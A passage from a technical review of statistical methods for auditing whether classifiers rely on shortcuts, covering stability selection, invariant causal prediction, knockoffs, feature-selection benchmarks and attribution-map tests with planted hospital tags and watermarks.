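A cluster passes if Θ(C) reaches the threshold. The five machine columns together have a frequency of 100%, so the shortcut becomes visible. Faletto and Bien show that the limits on false selections also hold for clusters, and that the method can report how often the selector picked each member. If a column is included in the cluster by mistake and the selector never picks it, its weight is zero.

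Faletto and Bien's method still needs clusters, which analysts can define from their knowledge of the subject or estimate from the data, for example by grouping highly correlated features. In an audit, an automatic rule can wrongly group the shortcut with the intended feature, because both are correlated with the label and therefore with each other. In the engineer's data, the correlation between the tag and the gap is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. A rule that merges features with correlations above 0.6 would put them in the same cluster, and the cluster's selection frequency of 100% would not show which of them the selector had used. A cut-off of 0.9 would keep them apart, but it would also fail to group the proxies in Faletto and Bien's simulation, whose correlation with one another is about 0.81. The limits on false selections hold for any division into clusters, so they cannot be used to detect this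 mistake.

Even with the right clusters, the engineer learns only that her selector consistently picks the machine columns and the gap. To separate the columns from the gap statistically, she needs data in which they behave differently.

### Adding a second hospital

Suppose she obtains radiographs from a second hospital, where the tag agrees with the label 50% of the time, no better than chance. The narrowed gap still agrees with the label 85% of the time.

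She could pool the data. If each hospital supplies half the radiographs, the tag's overall agreement with the label falls to 72.5%, and a selector that takes the single best feature will pick the gap in almost every half-sample. But if 90% of the radiographs come from the first hospital, the tag agrees with the label 90.5% of the time and the selector goes back to picking the tag. The choice switches when the first hospital supplies about 78% of the data.

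Comparing the hospitals with each other avoids this dependence. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, look for the direct causes of an outcome by asking which relationships stay the same across environments. If a set of features contains all the direct causes, then the distribution of the outcome given those features should not change when the environment changes other things. Their method, invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

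1. Take every possible set of features, including the empty set.
2. Test whether the outcome depends on that set in the same way in every environment, and discard the set if the test rejects this.
3. Return only the features that belong to every remaining set.

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, then with at least 95% probability, every feature the method returns is a direct cause. This is because the set of direct causes passes its own test with at least 95% probability, and when it does, no feature outside it can belong to every set that passes.

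The engineer has two features, so there are four sets to test. The table gives the probability of arthritis when all the features in a set are present, assuming half the patients at each hospital have arthritis.

| Set of features | First hospital | Second hospital | Same in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Narrowed gap | 85% | 85% | Yes |
| Tag | 95% | 50% | No |
| Narrowed gap and tag | 99% | 85% | No |

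The method discards both sets that contain the tag but keeps the empty set. Because the empty set has no features, the method returns none, so it avoids the shortcut but doesn't identify the intended feature.

The method can identify the gap only if the hospitals differ in a way that makes the empty set fail. Suppose narrowed gaps appear in 20% of patients at the second hospital instead of half, but a patient with a given gap has the same probability of the arthritis label at both hospitals. The share of arthritis labels at the second hospital is then 29%, so the empty set fails. The set containing only the gap still passes and the two sets with the tag still fail, so the method returns the gap. Peters and colleagues note that interventions on the effects of the outcome can only rule those variables out as causes. A second hospital that differs only in its tagging habit can therefore only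 rule out the tag.

This calculation treats the narrowed gap as a cause of the label, which is reasonable if a radiologist assigned the label by looking at the gap. If the label records the disease itself, the disease causes the gap. The probability of arthritis given a narrowed gap would then be lower at a hospital with fewer arthritis patients, about 70% instead of 85% at 29% prevalence. Every set would fail, and the method would again return nothing. A feature can therefore be what the developers intended without being a cause of the label. A cause can also be a shortcut. For example, a patient's age may help cause arthritis, but developers who want the classifier to judge the bones would treat age as a shortcut.

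The standard method also assumes that no environment changes the outcome directly and that no hidden variable influences both the outcome and its causes. Peters and colleagues describe an extension for some hidden variables, but its tests are much harder to compute. The environments must not be defined by the label or by anything the label affects, so the engineer could not create them by sorting her radiographs by tag. She also could not use random halves of one hospital's data, because the halves all come from the same distribution, so the empty set passes and the method normally returns nothing. Row resampling therefore cannot supply the evidence the method needs.

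Because of this caution, invariant causal prediction misses some causes. Peters and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets in each of 100 settings, and the method kept the probability of any false selection at or below 5%. For each of the competing methods, that probability reached 40% or more in some settings. But invariant causal prediction was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, while the competing method LiNGAM was the best in 54. Testing every set of features is also impractical when there are many, since 20 features give more than a million sets. For their data on 6,170 yeast genes, Peters and colleagues first narrowed the candidates to ten for each target gene.

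### Stable and predictive

*Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2019) uses the same comparison between environments. Its method, stabilized regression, scores each set of features on how little its relationship with the outcome changes and, separately, on how well it predicts the outcome. It discards the sets whose relationship changes too much. From the remaining sets, it keeps those that predict about as well as the best one and averages their predictions, rather than taking the intersection of the remaining sets. A feature is important if it appears in many of the sets that the method keeps.

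In the table above, the empty set and the set with the narrowed gap both pass the comparison, but only the gap helps to predict arthritis. The same idea would therefore select the gap, whereas invariant causal prediction returns nothing. The direction of causation between the gap and the label would not matter, provided that their relationship is the same at both hospitals.

Pfister and colleagues also study ordinary regression on data pooled across environments. In their linear model, the weights on unstable features, those whose relationship to the outcome changes, shrink to zero only as the differences between environments grow without limit. In one simulation, they trained on five environments with small shifts and tested on ten with shifts up to ten times as large. Where the unstable features made a difference, stabilized regression generalized to the new environments and ordinary regression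 did not.

They then add stability selection and apply it to the levels of 3,939 proteins in 315 mouse liver samples, with a low-fat and a high-fat diet as the two environments. The outcome is the level of one protein involved in making cholesterol. For each of the other proteins, they compute one selection frequency for having a stable relationship with the outcome and another for being predictive with a relationship that changes between diets. They use resampling to measure how repeatable each finding is, and the comparison between diets to determine whether the relationship itself is stable.

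For the two hospitals, this procedure should give the tag a high frequency as a predictive but unstable feature and the gap a high frequency as a stable one. An ordinary selection frequency would not distinguish between these two kinds of feature. Some proteins in the mouse data scored highly on both measures, and Pfister and colleagues conclude that the differences between the diets were too weak to classify these proteins as stable or unstable.

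Weak differences are a serious problem for an audit because failing to detect a change doesn't show that nothing changed. Suppose the tag agrees with the label 95% of the time at one hospital and 93% at the other, and the engineer has 250 radiographs from each. The difference is 0.02 and its standard error is about 0.021, so a test would usually miss it. Stabilized regression would then treat the tag as stable and select it because it predicts well.

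More radiographs would solve that problem, but they would not help if the tag agreed with the label exactly 95% of the time at every hospital in the data. Stabilized regression would treat such a tag as a legitimate stable predictor. In the extreme case of Pfister and colleagues' theory, where nothing differs between the environments, the method aims to select all useful predictors, including shortcuts.

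Invariant causal prediction can still exclude a tag of this kind if something else differs between the hospitals. If the gap causes the label and narrowed gaps are rarer at the second hospital, the surviving sets are the gap alone and the gap together with the tag. The method returns the gap because it is the only feature in both sets. Stabilized regression would keep both features, because together they predict better than the gap alone. If narrowed gaps were also equally common at the two hospitals, invariant causal prediction would return nothing. For an audit, returning nothing is the safer failure because it does not present the shortcut as a sound feature.

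Both methods therefore depend on which environments the auditor can find. As Müller and Berens (2026) explain in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, a related family of training methods assumes that the causal mechanism stays the same across environments while the spurious correlation varies. Hospitals that buy the same machines and follow the same guidelines may not provide that variation. Müller and Berens created it themselves by reversing the correlation between the training and test data. In one of their datasets, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and the potential shortcut is the patient's sex. They found that the models' reliance on a shortcut depended on how strongly it correlated with the label in training. To set up this test, they had to know the potential shortcut and have it recorded for the images.

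## Simulations with planted signals in tabular data

An experimenter who plants the signal in tabular data knows which columns carry information about the outcome. She can then run a selection method and count how many of those columns it selects and how many others it selects by mistake.

She can start from a real dataset and destroy the signal in chosen columns by shuffling (permuting) their values across the rows. A permuted column keeps its values but loses its link to the outcome and its correlation with any column she left alone or shuffled differently. Or she can leave the real columns unchanged and compute an artificial outcome from a few of them. The noise columns then stay correlated with the signal columns, which makes the test harder. She can also generate the whole table from random numbers, which gives her full control but may leave out difficulties found in real data.

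### Six genes among 4,082 permuted ones

Meinshausen and Bühlmann used permutation in their original demonstration. Their data has 115 samples. The outcome is the rate at which the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* produces riboflavin (vitamin B2), and the 4,088 columns record the activity of nearly all its genes. They picked six genes at random from the 200 most strongly associated with the outcome and permuted the other 4,082. They applied the same permutation to each, so the permuted genes kept their correlations with one another.

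With the ordinary Lasso, three of the six real genes stood out from the permuted ones as the penalty fell, but the other three did not. Cross-validation chose a model that included 14 permuted genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to enter were all real. With the randomised Lasso and α = 0.2, all six real genes ranked above every permuted gene.

This is a clear improvement in ranking, but it comes from one dataset and one choice of six genes, so it does not give an error rate. The six real genes are only probable signals, although the permuted genes are certainly noise, because Meinshausen and Bühlmann chose the six for their association with the outcome in the same 115 samples. The permutation also made the task easier, since a permuted gene can correlate with a real one only by chance. With 115 samples, such correlations are typically about 0.09, compared with 0.63 between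 the hospital tag and the narrowed gap in the engineer's radiographs.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann also tested stability selection on data with no signal. They took 160 random genes from the same dataset and looked for pairs that remain related after accounting for all the other genes. Each such pair is an edge in a graph with 12,720 possible edges. Their base selector was the graphical Lasso, which penalizes edges much as the Lasso penalizes coefficients. They set the threshold so that, by the theorem, there would be at most 30 false edges on average.

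They then permuted each gene separately, which removed all relationships between genes, so the correct graph had no edges. Stability selection chose very few edges or none, while the graphical Lasso alone chose many more. This confirms that the bound works when its assumptions nearly hold, because separate permutations make all possible edges similar noise, which is close to the exchangeability that the theorem requires.

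### Knockoffs

A permuted column is a poor benchmark for a real one if the real columns are correlated. Suppose a gene has no effect but is correlated with a gene that does. It will tend to score higher than a permuted copy of itself, because permutation removes the correlation. A knockoff is an artificial copy that keeps the feature's correlations with the other features but carries no further information about the label. Barber and Candès introduced knockoffs in 2015, and Gyawali, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models*, describe the procedure as follows:

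1. Make a knockoff of every feature without using the labels. Swapping any feature with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
2. Fit one model to the original features and the knockoffs together, and compute an importance score for each. Call the scores Z_j for feature j and Z̃_j for its knockoff.
3. Compute the difference W_j = Z_j − Z̃_j. If the feature is irrelevant, W_j is as likely to be negative as positive.
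4. Find the smallest cut-off T above zero that satisfies the inequality below, and select the features for which W_j is at least T.

(1 + number of features with W_j ≤ −T) / (number of features with W_j ≥ T) ≤ q

Here q is the target false discovery rate, the expected share of selections that are false. The number of large negative differences estimates how many irrelevant features have large positive ones. If 24 features lie above a cut-off and three lie below its negative, the ratio is (3 + 1)/24, or about 0.17. That cut-off meets a target of 20% but not 10%.

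The guarantee holds for any model and any number of rows if the experimenter knows the joint distribution of the features. Because of the 1 in the numerator, a procedure with a target of 10% must select at least ten features or none, even if no feature has a negative difference. If a label depends on only two features, the procedure will usually select none at that target.

As with Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound, the hospital tag would not count as a false discovery, because it helps predict the label even when the other features are known. The tag agrees with the label 95% of the time. If the narrowed gap is the only other feature, the tag's knockoff is built to imitate the tag from the gap alone and would agree with the label about 72% of the time, so the tag would clearly score higher than its knockoff.

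Nearly identical columns are a problem for knockoffs too. Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a common construction in which the most strongly correlated columns limit how different every knockoff can be from its original. With this construction, if two of the engineer's machine columns have a correlation of 0.99, every feature in the table will have a correlation of at least 0.98 with its own knockoff. The differences W_j will then be close to zero, even for features unrelated to the machine. Other constructions can avoid this for the unrelated features, but the knockoff of a near-duplicate column must always closely resemble the original.

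### Setting the threshold with artificial noise

Stability selection can also use artificial features. The method in *Stabl*, designed to find biological markers of disease, adds artificial noise features, which can be knockoffs, to the table and runs stability selection on all the columns together. The number of artificial features that pass a given threshold indicates how many of the table's original noise features are likely to pass it. The method uses this number to estimate the share of false selections at each threshold and chooses its threshold based on those estimates.

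The method's developers tested it on generated tables with between 100 and 10,000 features, 10, 25 or 50 of them informative. For each number of features, they generated 50,000 rows and held out 40,000 to measure prediction error. From the remaining 10,000, they drew 50 samples at sizes between 30 and 1,000 rows. They compared the method with the Lasso and with fixed selection thresholds of 30%, 50% and 80%, and measured the overlap between the selected and the informative features. The threshold the method chose varied with the size of the table and the number of informative features, which is a reason not to use one fixed threshold for every table.

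On real data, the method selected far fewer features than the elastic net, a relative of the Lasso that tends to keep correlated features together. It selected a median of 11 features for predicting preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, compared with 3,220 for the elastic net. Both methods scored 0.83, where guessing would score 0.5. For COVID-19, it selected a median of 7 features compared with 31.5, and scored 0.75 compared with 0.77 on a separate group of patients. These results show that a short list of features can predict about as well as a long one, but they don't establish whether the short list contains the right features.

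The thresholds in these two examples were 42% and 33%. The bounds of Meinshausen and Bühlmann and of Shah and Samworth limit false selections only when the threshold is above 50%, so they don't apply here. The user has to assume that the artificial features behave like the real noise in the table.

### Nonlinear signals and tree ensembles

The Lasso models linear effects, but classifiers can also learn nonlinear ones. Melikechi and colleagues tested integrated path stability selection with importance scores from random forests and gradient boosting. A random forest averages many decision trees, each grown with some randomness, while gradient boosting adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. In both, a feature's score measures how much the splits that use it improve the trees.

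One simulation used 500 normally distributed features, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring features. Between 5 and 15 features mattered, and each contributed exp(−X²) to the signal. This function has the same value for X and −X, so the outcome has no linear correlation with any feature, and the Lasso version of the method found essentially nothing. With 500 rows, a continuous outcome and a target false discovery rate of 10%, the version with boosting found 70% of the important features and the version with random forests found 40%. The other methods with error control found almost none, including several based on knockoffs, even though these were given the true distribution of the features. The minimum of ten selections may explain part of that failure, since some of the simulated datasets had fewer than ten important features.

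Melikechi and colleagues' other simulation used real gene activity from 569 patients with ovarian cancer. In each trial, they drew 500 patients and 500, 2,000 or 5,000 genes, and chose between 10 and 30 of those genes to carry the signal. They divided the chosen genes into groups, added up the gene activity in each group, applied a random nonlinear function to each sum, and combined the results with noise to produce the outcome. They ran 100 trials for each number of genes, both for continuous outcomes and for classification.

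The version with boosting kept the false discovery rate at or below its target throughout, and it consistently found many more of the important genes than the other methods with error control. The Lasso version exceeded its target. Knockoffs with the Lasso and with random forests also exceeded theirs when there were 5,000 genes. Boruta and Vita, two popular random-forest methods without error control, usually had false discovery rates above 75%. DeepPINK, which combines knockoffs with a neural network, found the smallest share of important genes in almost every experiment.

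This is stronger evidence than the riboflavin demonstration because the real genes kept their correlations, which reached about 0.95, so a noise gene could closely resemble a signal gene. Melikechi and colleagues also repeated the test with many random choices of signal. However, the selection frequencies again describe a training procedure, not a particular classifier.

An auditor can use permutation importance on a finished neural network, unlike a score based on tree splits. When Melikechi and colleagues tried it with both kinds of tree ensemble, the false discovery rate stayed at its target, but the method found fewer of the important features. They suggest that permutation importance spreads the scores more evenly, which makes important features harder to distinguish from the rest.

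### How much noise neural methods can tolerate

Scores from neural networks did worse in a direct comparison. In *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2024) generated tables of 1,000 rows in which only a few columns determined the label, then added columns of noise, up to a total of 2,048 columns.

The simulations used several kinds of signal. In the ring data, a row is positive if its values in two columns, plotted as a point, fall on a ring. In the "exclusive or" data, a row is positive if one of two columns is above one half and the other is below. Neither column predicts the label alone, so a method has to use them together. Other tables combined the two signals, with or without two more columns whose noisy sum also affected the label.

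Passemiers and colleagues measured the percentage of a dataset's p signal columns that each method ranked among its top p. The table below averages these percentages over all dataset sizes, including the smallest, which had no noise columns and therefore gave every method a perfect score.

| Method | Ring | Exclusive or | Both | Both, with sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100 | 55 | 89 | 85 |
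| mRMR | 100 | 11 | 82 | 75 |
| LassoNet | 35 | 82 | 45 | 64 |
| Saliency maps | 32 | 58 | 35 | 54 |
| DeepPINK | 21 | 34 | 21 | 48 |

The mRMR method searches for columns that are informative without duplicating one another. Saliency maps score a column by the gradient, or how fast the network's output changes with the column's value.

On the ring data, every predictive model except the random forest performed close to chance once the table had more than 32 columns. On the exclusive-or data, LassoNet found both signal columns in every table with up to 512 columns, while most methods became much worse from 128 columns. When the table contained both the ring and exclusive-or signals, LassoNet's rankings became random at 1,024 columns, and the other neural methods' rankings were close to random from 256.

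The importance scores may have described the networks accurately even in these failures. When Passemiers and colleagues trained a network on 64 columns of pure noise without stopping early, it fitted the labels of all 1,000 rows. A saliency map that highlights noise columns in such a network may accurately describe what the network relies on, but the benchmark counts the map as a failure because it compares each ranking with the columns that determine the label.

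Other results in the benchmark suggest that the problem lay largely with the networks. Passemiers and colleagues also measured reliance more directly, by removing or shuffling columns and recording the effect. These two methods ranked about 30% of the ring's signal columns at the top, about the same as saliency maps. Even after a 12-hour search for better training settings, the resulting networks scored only 0.57 on the ring data.

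An auditor should therefore check that a classifier predicts well on new data before concluding that the features it finds important are related to the label. If she instead wants to know what the classifier relies on, a noise column near the top of the ranking may be what she needs to find. Passemiers and colleagues suggest that combining bootstrap runs might make the feature scores of neural networks more stable, but they did not test this because of the computation required.

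### Averaging scores over training

Gyawali and colleagues combined many sets of importance scores, taken from different stages and settings of training rather than from different resamples. They first trained networks five times on each of two standard image collections, with different initial weights each time. The scores from the best networks in the five runs were hardly correlated. Features with weak signals or strong correlations with other features were the least stable. Averaging the scores over all epochs (passes through the training data) made the runs agree much better on handwritten digits but only slightly better on photographs of objects.

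Gyawali and colleagues planted signals in a table with 1,000 rows and 500 features, of which 25 had a linear effect on the outcome. Three hidden factors influenced all the features and so made them correlated. The researchers trained networks with three depths and 100 penalty settings for 300 epochs each, which produced 90,000 snapshots for each simulated dataset. Developers would usually keep only the snapshot with the lowest validation error.

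At one signal strength and a target false discovery rate of 20%, knockoffs with the scores from the lowest-error snapshot found 52.7% of the signal features. The best of the 90,000 settings found 61.5%, so the snapshot with the lowest error was not the best one for selecting features. Averaging the scores from the 500 snapshots with the lowest errors raised the result to 55.9%, and averaging those from 500 snapshots drawn with a preference for statistically influential scores raised it to 60.0%.

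On real protein data from 675 people with and without Alzheimer's disease, the usual snapshot selected 46 proteins, and the two selective averages selected 60 and 61. Averaging all the snapshots selected only 8, because many snapshots from early or unsuccessful training were poor. Nobody knows which proteins matter, so a longer list is an improvement only if the knockoffs control the false discoveries.

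The snapshots all use the same rows, so averaging them reduces the randomness of training but does not remove chance associations in the data. The average could also hide a shortcut that the hospital's own network relies on but most of the others do not.

### False-discovery guarantees for deep networks

Knockoffs require the distribution of the features, which is rarely known. Sawaya (2025), in *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection*, proves a guarantee for deep networks that does without knockoffs:

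1. Split the rows into two halves and train a network on each.
2. For each network and each feature, add up the gradients of the output over all the rows in that half.
3. Give the feature a positive score if the two sums have the same sign and a negative score if they have opposite signs. The size of the score can be the smaller of the two sums, ignoring their signs.
4. Choose a cut-off by using the negative scores to estimate how many irrelevant features have positive ones.

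For an irrelevant feature, each sum is about as likely to be positive as negative, so the two halves agree only by chance. Shah and Samworth's complementary pairs rely on a similar idea but use many splits, whereas Sawaya's theorem uses one. Sawaya suggests combining several splits to recover some of the accuracy lost by training on half the data.

The theorem covers networks of any depth at any point in training, but it makes strong assumptions about the data. The label may depend on the features only through far fewer weighted sums than there are features. Any rotation of the features that preserves those sums must not change the distribution of the data. Independent normal features satisfy this condition, but discrete features do not, so the theorem does not cover a table with a column that records whether a hospital tag is present.

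The network's first layer must connect every input to every unit, and its initial weights must be random, with no preferred direction. Ordinary convolutional networks for images don't meet the first condition, and networks that start from pretrained weights don't meet the second.

The guarantee also places no limit on how many relevant features the method misses. Sawaya simulated 500 independent normal features, half of which affected the outcome, with a target false discovery rate of 10%. The measured rate was between 5% and 10%, but the share of relevant features found depended heavily on the number of rows:

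| Rows | Fully connected network | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 83% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 19% | 55% | 64% |
| 500 | 3% | 6% | 4% |

The convolutional and recurrent networks had an added first layer of the required kind. With 500 rows, the method controls false discoveries mainly by selecting almost nothing, so an auditor who got an empty list would learn very little about the label or the network.

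Liao and colleagues train a network on the features and their knockoffs with a Lasso-type penalty, and score each connection by the largest penalty at which its weight remains non-zero. A feature's score is the sum of the scores of its connections to the first layer. They train the network several times on the same rows and keep the features selected in at least half of the runs. The selection frequency therefore measures stability across seeds, not across resamples.

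In one simulation, 33 of 100 normally distributed features were relevant and the target false discovery rate was 10%. Single runs found 43% of the relevant features and a vote over ten runs found 79%, with no false discoveries in either case. With another version of the score, which also uses the deeper layers, single runs found 94% of the relevant features with a false discovery rate of 15%. The vote eliminated the false discoveries but found only 48% of the relevant features.

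Some of the reported gains are too large to come from voting alone. In a simulation with three classes and 20 relevant features, single runs found 25% of the relevant features on average, while the vote found all of them. But if relevant features appear in 25% of the runs on average, at most half of them can appear in at least 50% of the runs. Either the runs in the vote found many more relevant features than the reported single runs, or one of the figures is wrong.

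Liao and colleagues present their results as empirical evidence, not as a guarantee. Their knockoffs reproduce the correlations between features but not necessarily the rest of the distribution, and the false discovery rate exceeded its target in some simulations with strongly skewed features. Their cut-off also omits the 1 in the numerator of the knockoff formula, so the method can select fewer than ten features at a target of 10%, but its estimate of false discoveries is less conservative.

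### When an informative column is the wrong one

These simulations can show that a method is unsuitable. If a method cannot find two signal columns among 128 when the others are independent noise, an auditor has no reason to trust it on a similar table with complicated correlations. Success is harder to interpret, because the experimenters treat every column that carries signal as a correct selection. If Meinshausen and Bühlmann had called one of their six genes a shortcut, the randomised Lasso would still have ranked it above all the permuted genes. Artificial noise does not solve this problem, since a shortcut predicts the label far better than noise.

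Passemiers and colleagues' remaining simulated dataset comes closest to including shortcuts. Of its 81 predictive columns, seven are causes of the label, and the rest predict it only because they share a cause with it. The best method, which scores the columns used by a random forest, put an average of two of the seven causes among its top seven columns. Most other methods put one there.

This shows how hard it is to pick out causes, but the shared causes only partly explain the poor results. When Passemiers and colleagues counted all 81 predictive columns as correct, the best method still ranked only 13% of them in its top 81. The experimenters also did not designate any column in the dataset as unwanted.

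All these counts also depend on each signal having its own column. Researchers can apply a knockoff filter to other lists of features, such as the units of a sparse autoencoder, if each feature keeps the same meaning across examples. A pixel's meaning changes from image to image, so experimenters who plant shortcuts in images need to record where they put each shortcut or measure how the classifier's answers change when they remove it.

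## Planted shortcuts in image and text classifiers

An experimenter can plant a shortcut in images, train a classifier on them, confirm that it relies on the shortcut, and then test whether an auditing method detects this. Adebayo and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2022. They trained networks to sort X-rays of children's hands into five age groups, X-rays of knees into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. The planted shortcut was a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background, and each marked a single class. For example, they pasted the tag onto every hand X-ray from the age group just before puberty.

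### Verifying reliance first

A network may or may not learn a planted shortcut, so Adebayo and colleagues first measured its reliance with the pasting test described earlier. They call the result the spurious score. For a shortcut that marks class j, this is

score = P(the answer is j after adding the shortcut, given that it was not j before)

The researchers called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts. Networks with scores in between belonged to neither group, so the tests compared networks that relied strongly on a shortcut with networks that relied on almost none.

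They then applied four attribution methods, which each produce a map by scoring every pixel in the image. The simplest uses the gradient, SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients adds them up along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it works back through the network. The researchers compared maps using a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images and is far below 0.1 for random ones. As a rule of thumb, they treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range over the four methods when the shortcut was the tag.

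| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: spurious network on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| False alarm: normal network on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| False alarm: normal and spurious networks, both on a tagged image | 0.51–0.68 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.59–0.73 |
| Cause for concern: normal and spurious networks, both on an untagged image | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

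The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but almost as much when the network did not. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the normal network's map resembled the tag more closely (0.76) than the spurious network's map (0.71). Guided backpropagation was best at detection but also gave the most false alarms. All four methods performed poorly when the shortcut was a blurred background.

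The last row applies to an engineer who has only untagged images. With guided backpropagation, the two networks' maps were quite similar, so she would have little reason to suspect the spurious network. The maps did differ under the other three methods, which gave values between 0.32 and 0.42. But she has only one network, so she could not compare them, and an odd-looking map of an untagged knee would not lead her to look for a tag.

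Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which uses example images of a concept to find the direction in a network's internal activations that separates them from other images. It then measures how sensitive a class score is to changes in that direction. When the researchers supplied the tag and the stripes as concepts, TCAV detected reliance on them, but it was less successful with the blur. When they supplied only parts of the hand and wrist that a radiologist would inspect, a statistical test showed no difference between the normal and spurious networks. They had fitted each direction 100 times to guard against chance findings. This repetition makes the result for a supplied concept more reliable, but it cannot reveal reliance on a tag that was not supplied as a concept.

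Another method ranked the training images by their influence on a particular answer. It revealed the shortcut only if the engineer started with an image that contained it.

### Two hundred people with the explanations in hand

To test whether these explanations help people, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts, but not the others. The table gives the median ratings.

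| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Spurious network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, each explanation lowered the median rating of the spurious network from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so participants became less confident in it but did not reject it. Influential training images lowered the rating of the normal network by the same amount. Only the participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious network.

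### One watermark and three training sets

The false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues reported suggest that an attribution map may show what stands out in an image more than what the network uses. Clark and colleagues tested this in 2026 with the watermarked cats and dogs described earlier. They added a third version of the same 9,600 pictures, with no watermark, to the unevenly and evenly marked sets. They trained 25 networks on each version and tested every network on held-out pictures of all three kinds. The table uses the same score as before, where guessing gives 0.5.

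| Watermark in training | Tested on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested on half of each | Tested on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The drop from 0.92 to 0.79 in the first row revealed reliance on the watermark. The networks in the second row did equally well on every test. Those in the third row did slightly worse on watermarked pictures, which suggests that an unfamiliar watermark interfered with their classification.

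The attribution scores did not follow this pattern. Clark and colleagues measured the watermark's relative importance:

relative importance = average score per pixel in the watermark / average score per pixel in the whole picture

The table shows the mean values for watermarked pictures of cats. A value of 2 means the method gave the watermark's pixels twice the average score. Gradient SHAP compares the picture with a blank one, and layer-wise relevance propagation divides the network's output among the units in each layer, working back to the pixels. The edge filter finds sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

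| Method | Uneven watermark in training | Even watermark in training | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| Relevance propagation, ε variant | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| Relevance propagation, αβ variant | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

In the same pictures without the watermark, the five attribution methods gave the watermark's area a relative importance between about 1.0 and 1.25. Whether the test picture had the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method. When Clark and colleagues compared only the networks trained on uneven and even watermarks, the training data explained no more than 3% of the variation.

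Some of the highlighting may be correct. A network trained on evenly marked pictures may use the watermark to clean up the pixels underneath it, and a watermark that disturbs a network does affect its output. But all five methods ranked the networks in the wrong order. They gave the watermark the highest scores in networks trained without watermarks, although it reduced those networks' accuracy much less than that of the networks that had learned it as a shortcut.

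Clark and colleagues found similar results with a shortcut that covers the whole picture. They darkened half of the animal photographs in a set and lightened half of the vehicle photographs. Networks trained on these photographs scored 0.97 on similar ones but only 0.64 when both changes were equally common in the two classes. With every method except deconvolution, scores for lightness rose with the brightness of the picture, whatever the training data.

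### What stability selection would do with these scores

Clark and colleagues did not use stability selection, so the following is an inference from their averages. Suppose an auditor computes integrated gradients for a random half of the watermarked pictures and keeps any region whose average relative importance is above 1.5. Across the three training sets, the watermark averages between 1.64 and 2.44 for cats and dogs. In a half-sample of either animal, the standard error would be less than 0.02, and every average is more than ten standard errors above the cut-off. The watermark's selection frequency would be close to 1 whether the networks had learned it as a shortcut, learned that it was uninformative, or been trained without it.

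The edge filter would pass the same test in nearly every half-sample, averaging 1.79 for cats and 1.58 for dogs, so an auditor could get a selection frequency near 1 without a classifier.

Retraining the network for each resample would make the scores vary more. Clark and colleagues' averages combine five networks, so they do not show exactly how often a single network's score would fall below the cut-off. But the watermark raised the scores in all the settings they studied, so this kind of selector would probably keep it in most resamples.

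Averaging over resamples cannot correct this bias because it reduces only variance. If an attribution method adds 0.7 to the watermark's relative importance in every picture, the average over 100 resamples is more precise but still 0.7 too high.

A higher cut-off would not solve the problem either. For integrated gradients, a cut-off of 1.76 would separate the average for networks that had learned the shortcut from the average for networks trained on even watermarks, but it would still keep the watermark for networks that had never seen one. To find this value, the auditor would also have to train networks whose reliance on the watermark she already knew.

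Attribution methods can also understate a watermark's importance. Clark and colleagues reversed the usual image coding, in which brighter pixels have higher values, and trained new networks. These relied on the watermark as much as before, as shown by the fall in their score from 0.92 to 0.78 when it became uninformative. But with gradient SHAP and the ε variant of relevance propagation, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of its area. A selector based on one of these methods could miss a watermark in many resamples even though every network relied on it.

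These results come from small convolutional networks, with the attribution methods at their default settings. Clark and colleagues did not measure how highly the methods scored the animals. If the animals scored higher than the watermark, a selector that kept only the top region would leave the watermark out.

### Hiding a concept that someone has named

An auditor can avoid attribution scores by changing the input and watching the output, as the spurious score does. To paste in a tag, however, she needs to know what it looks like. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, require only a name for it. Their method works as follows:

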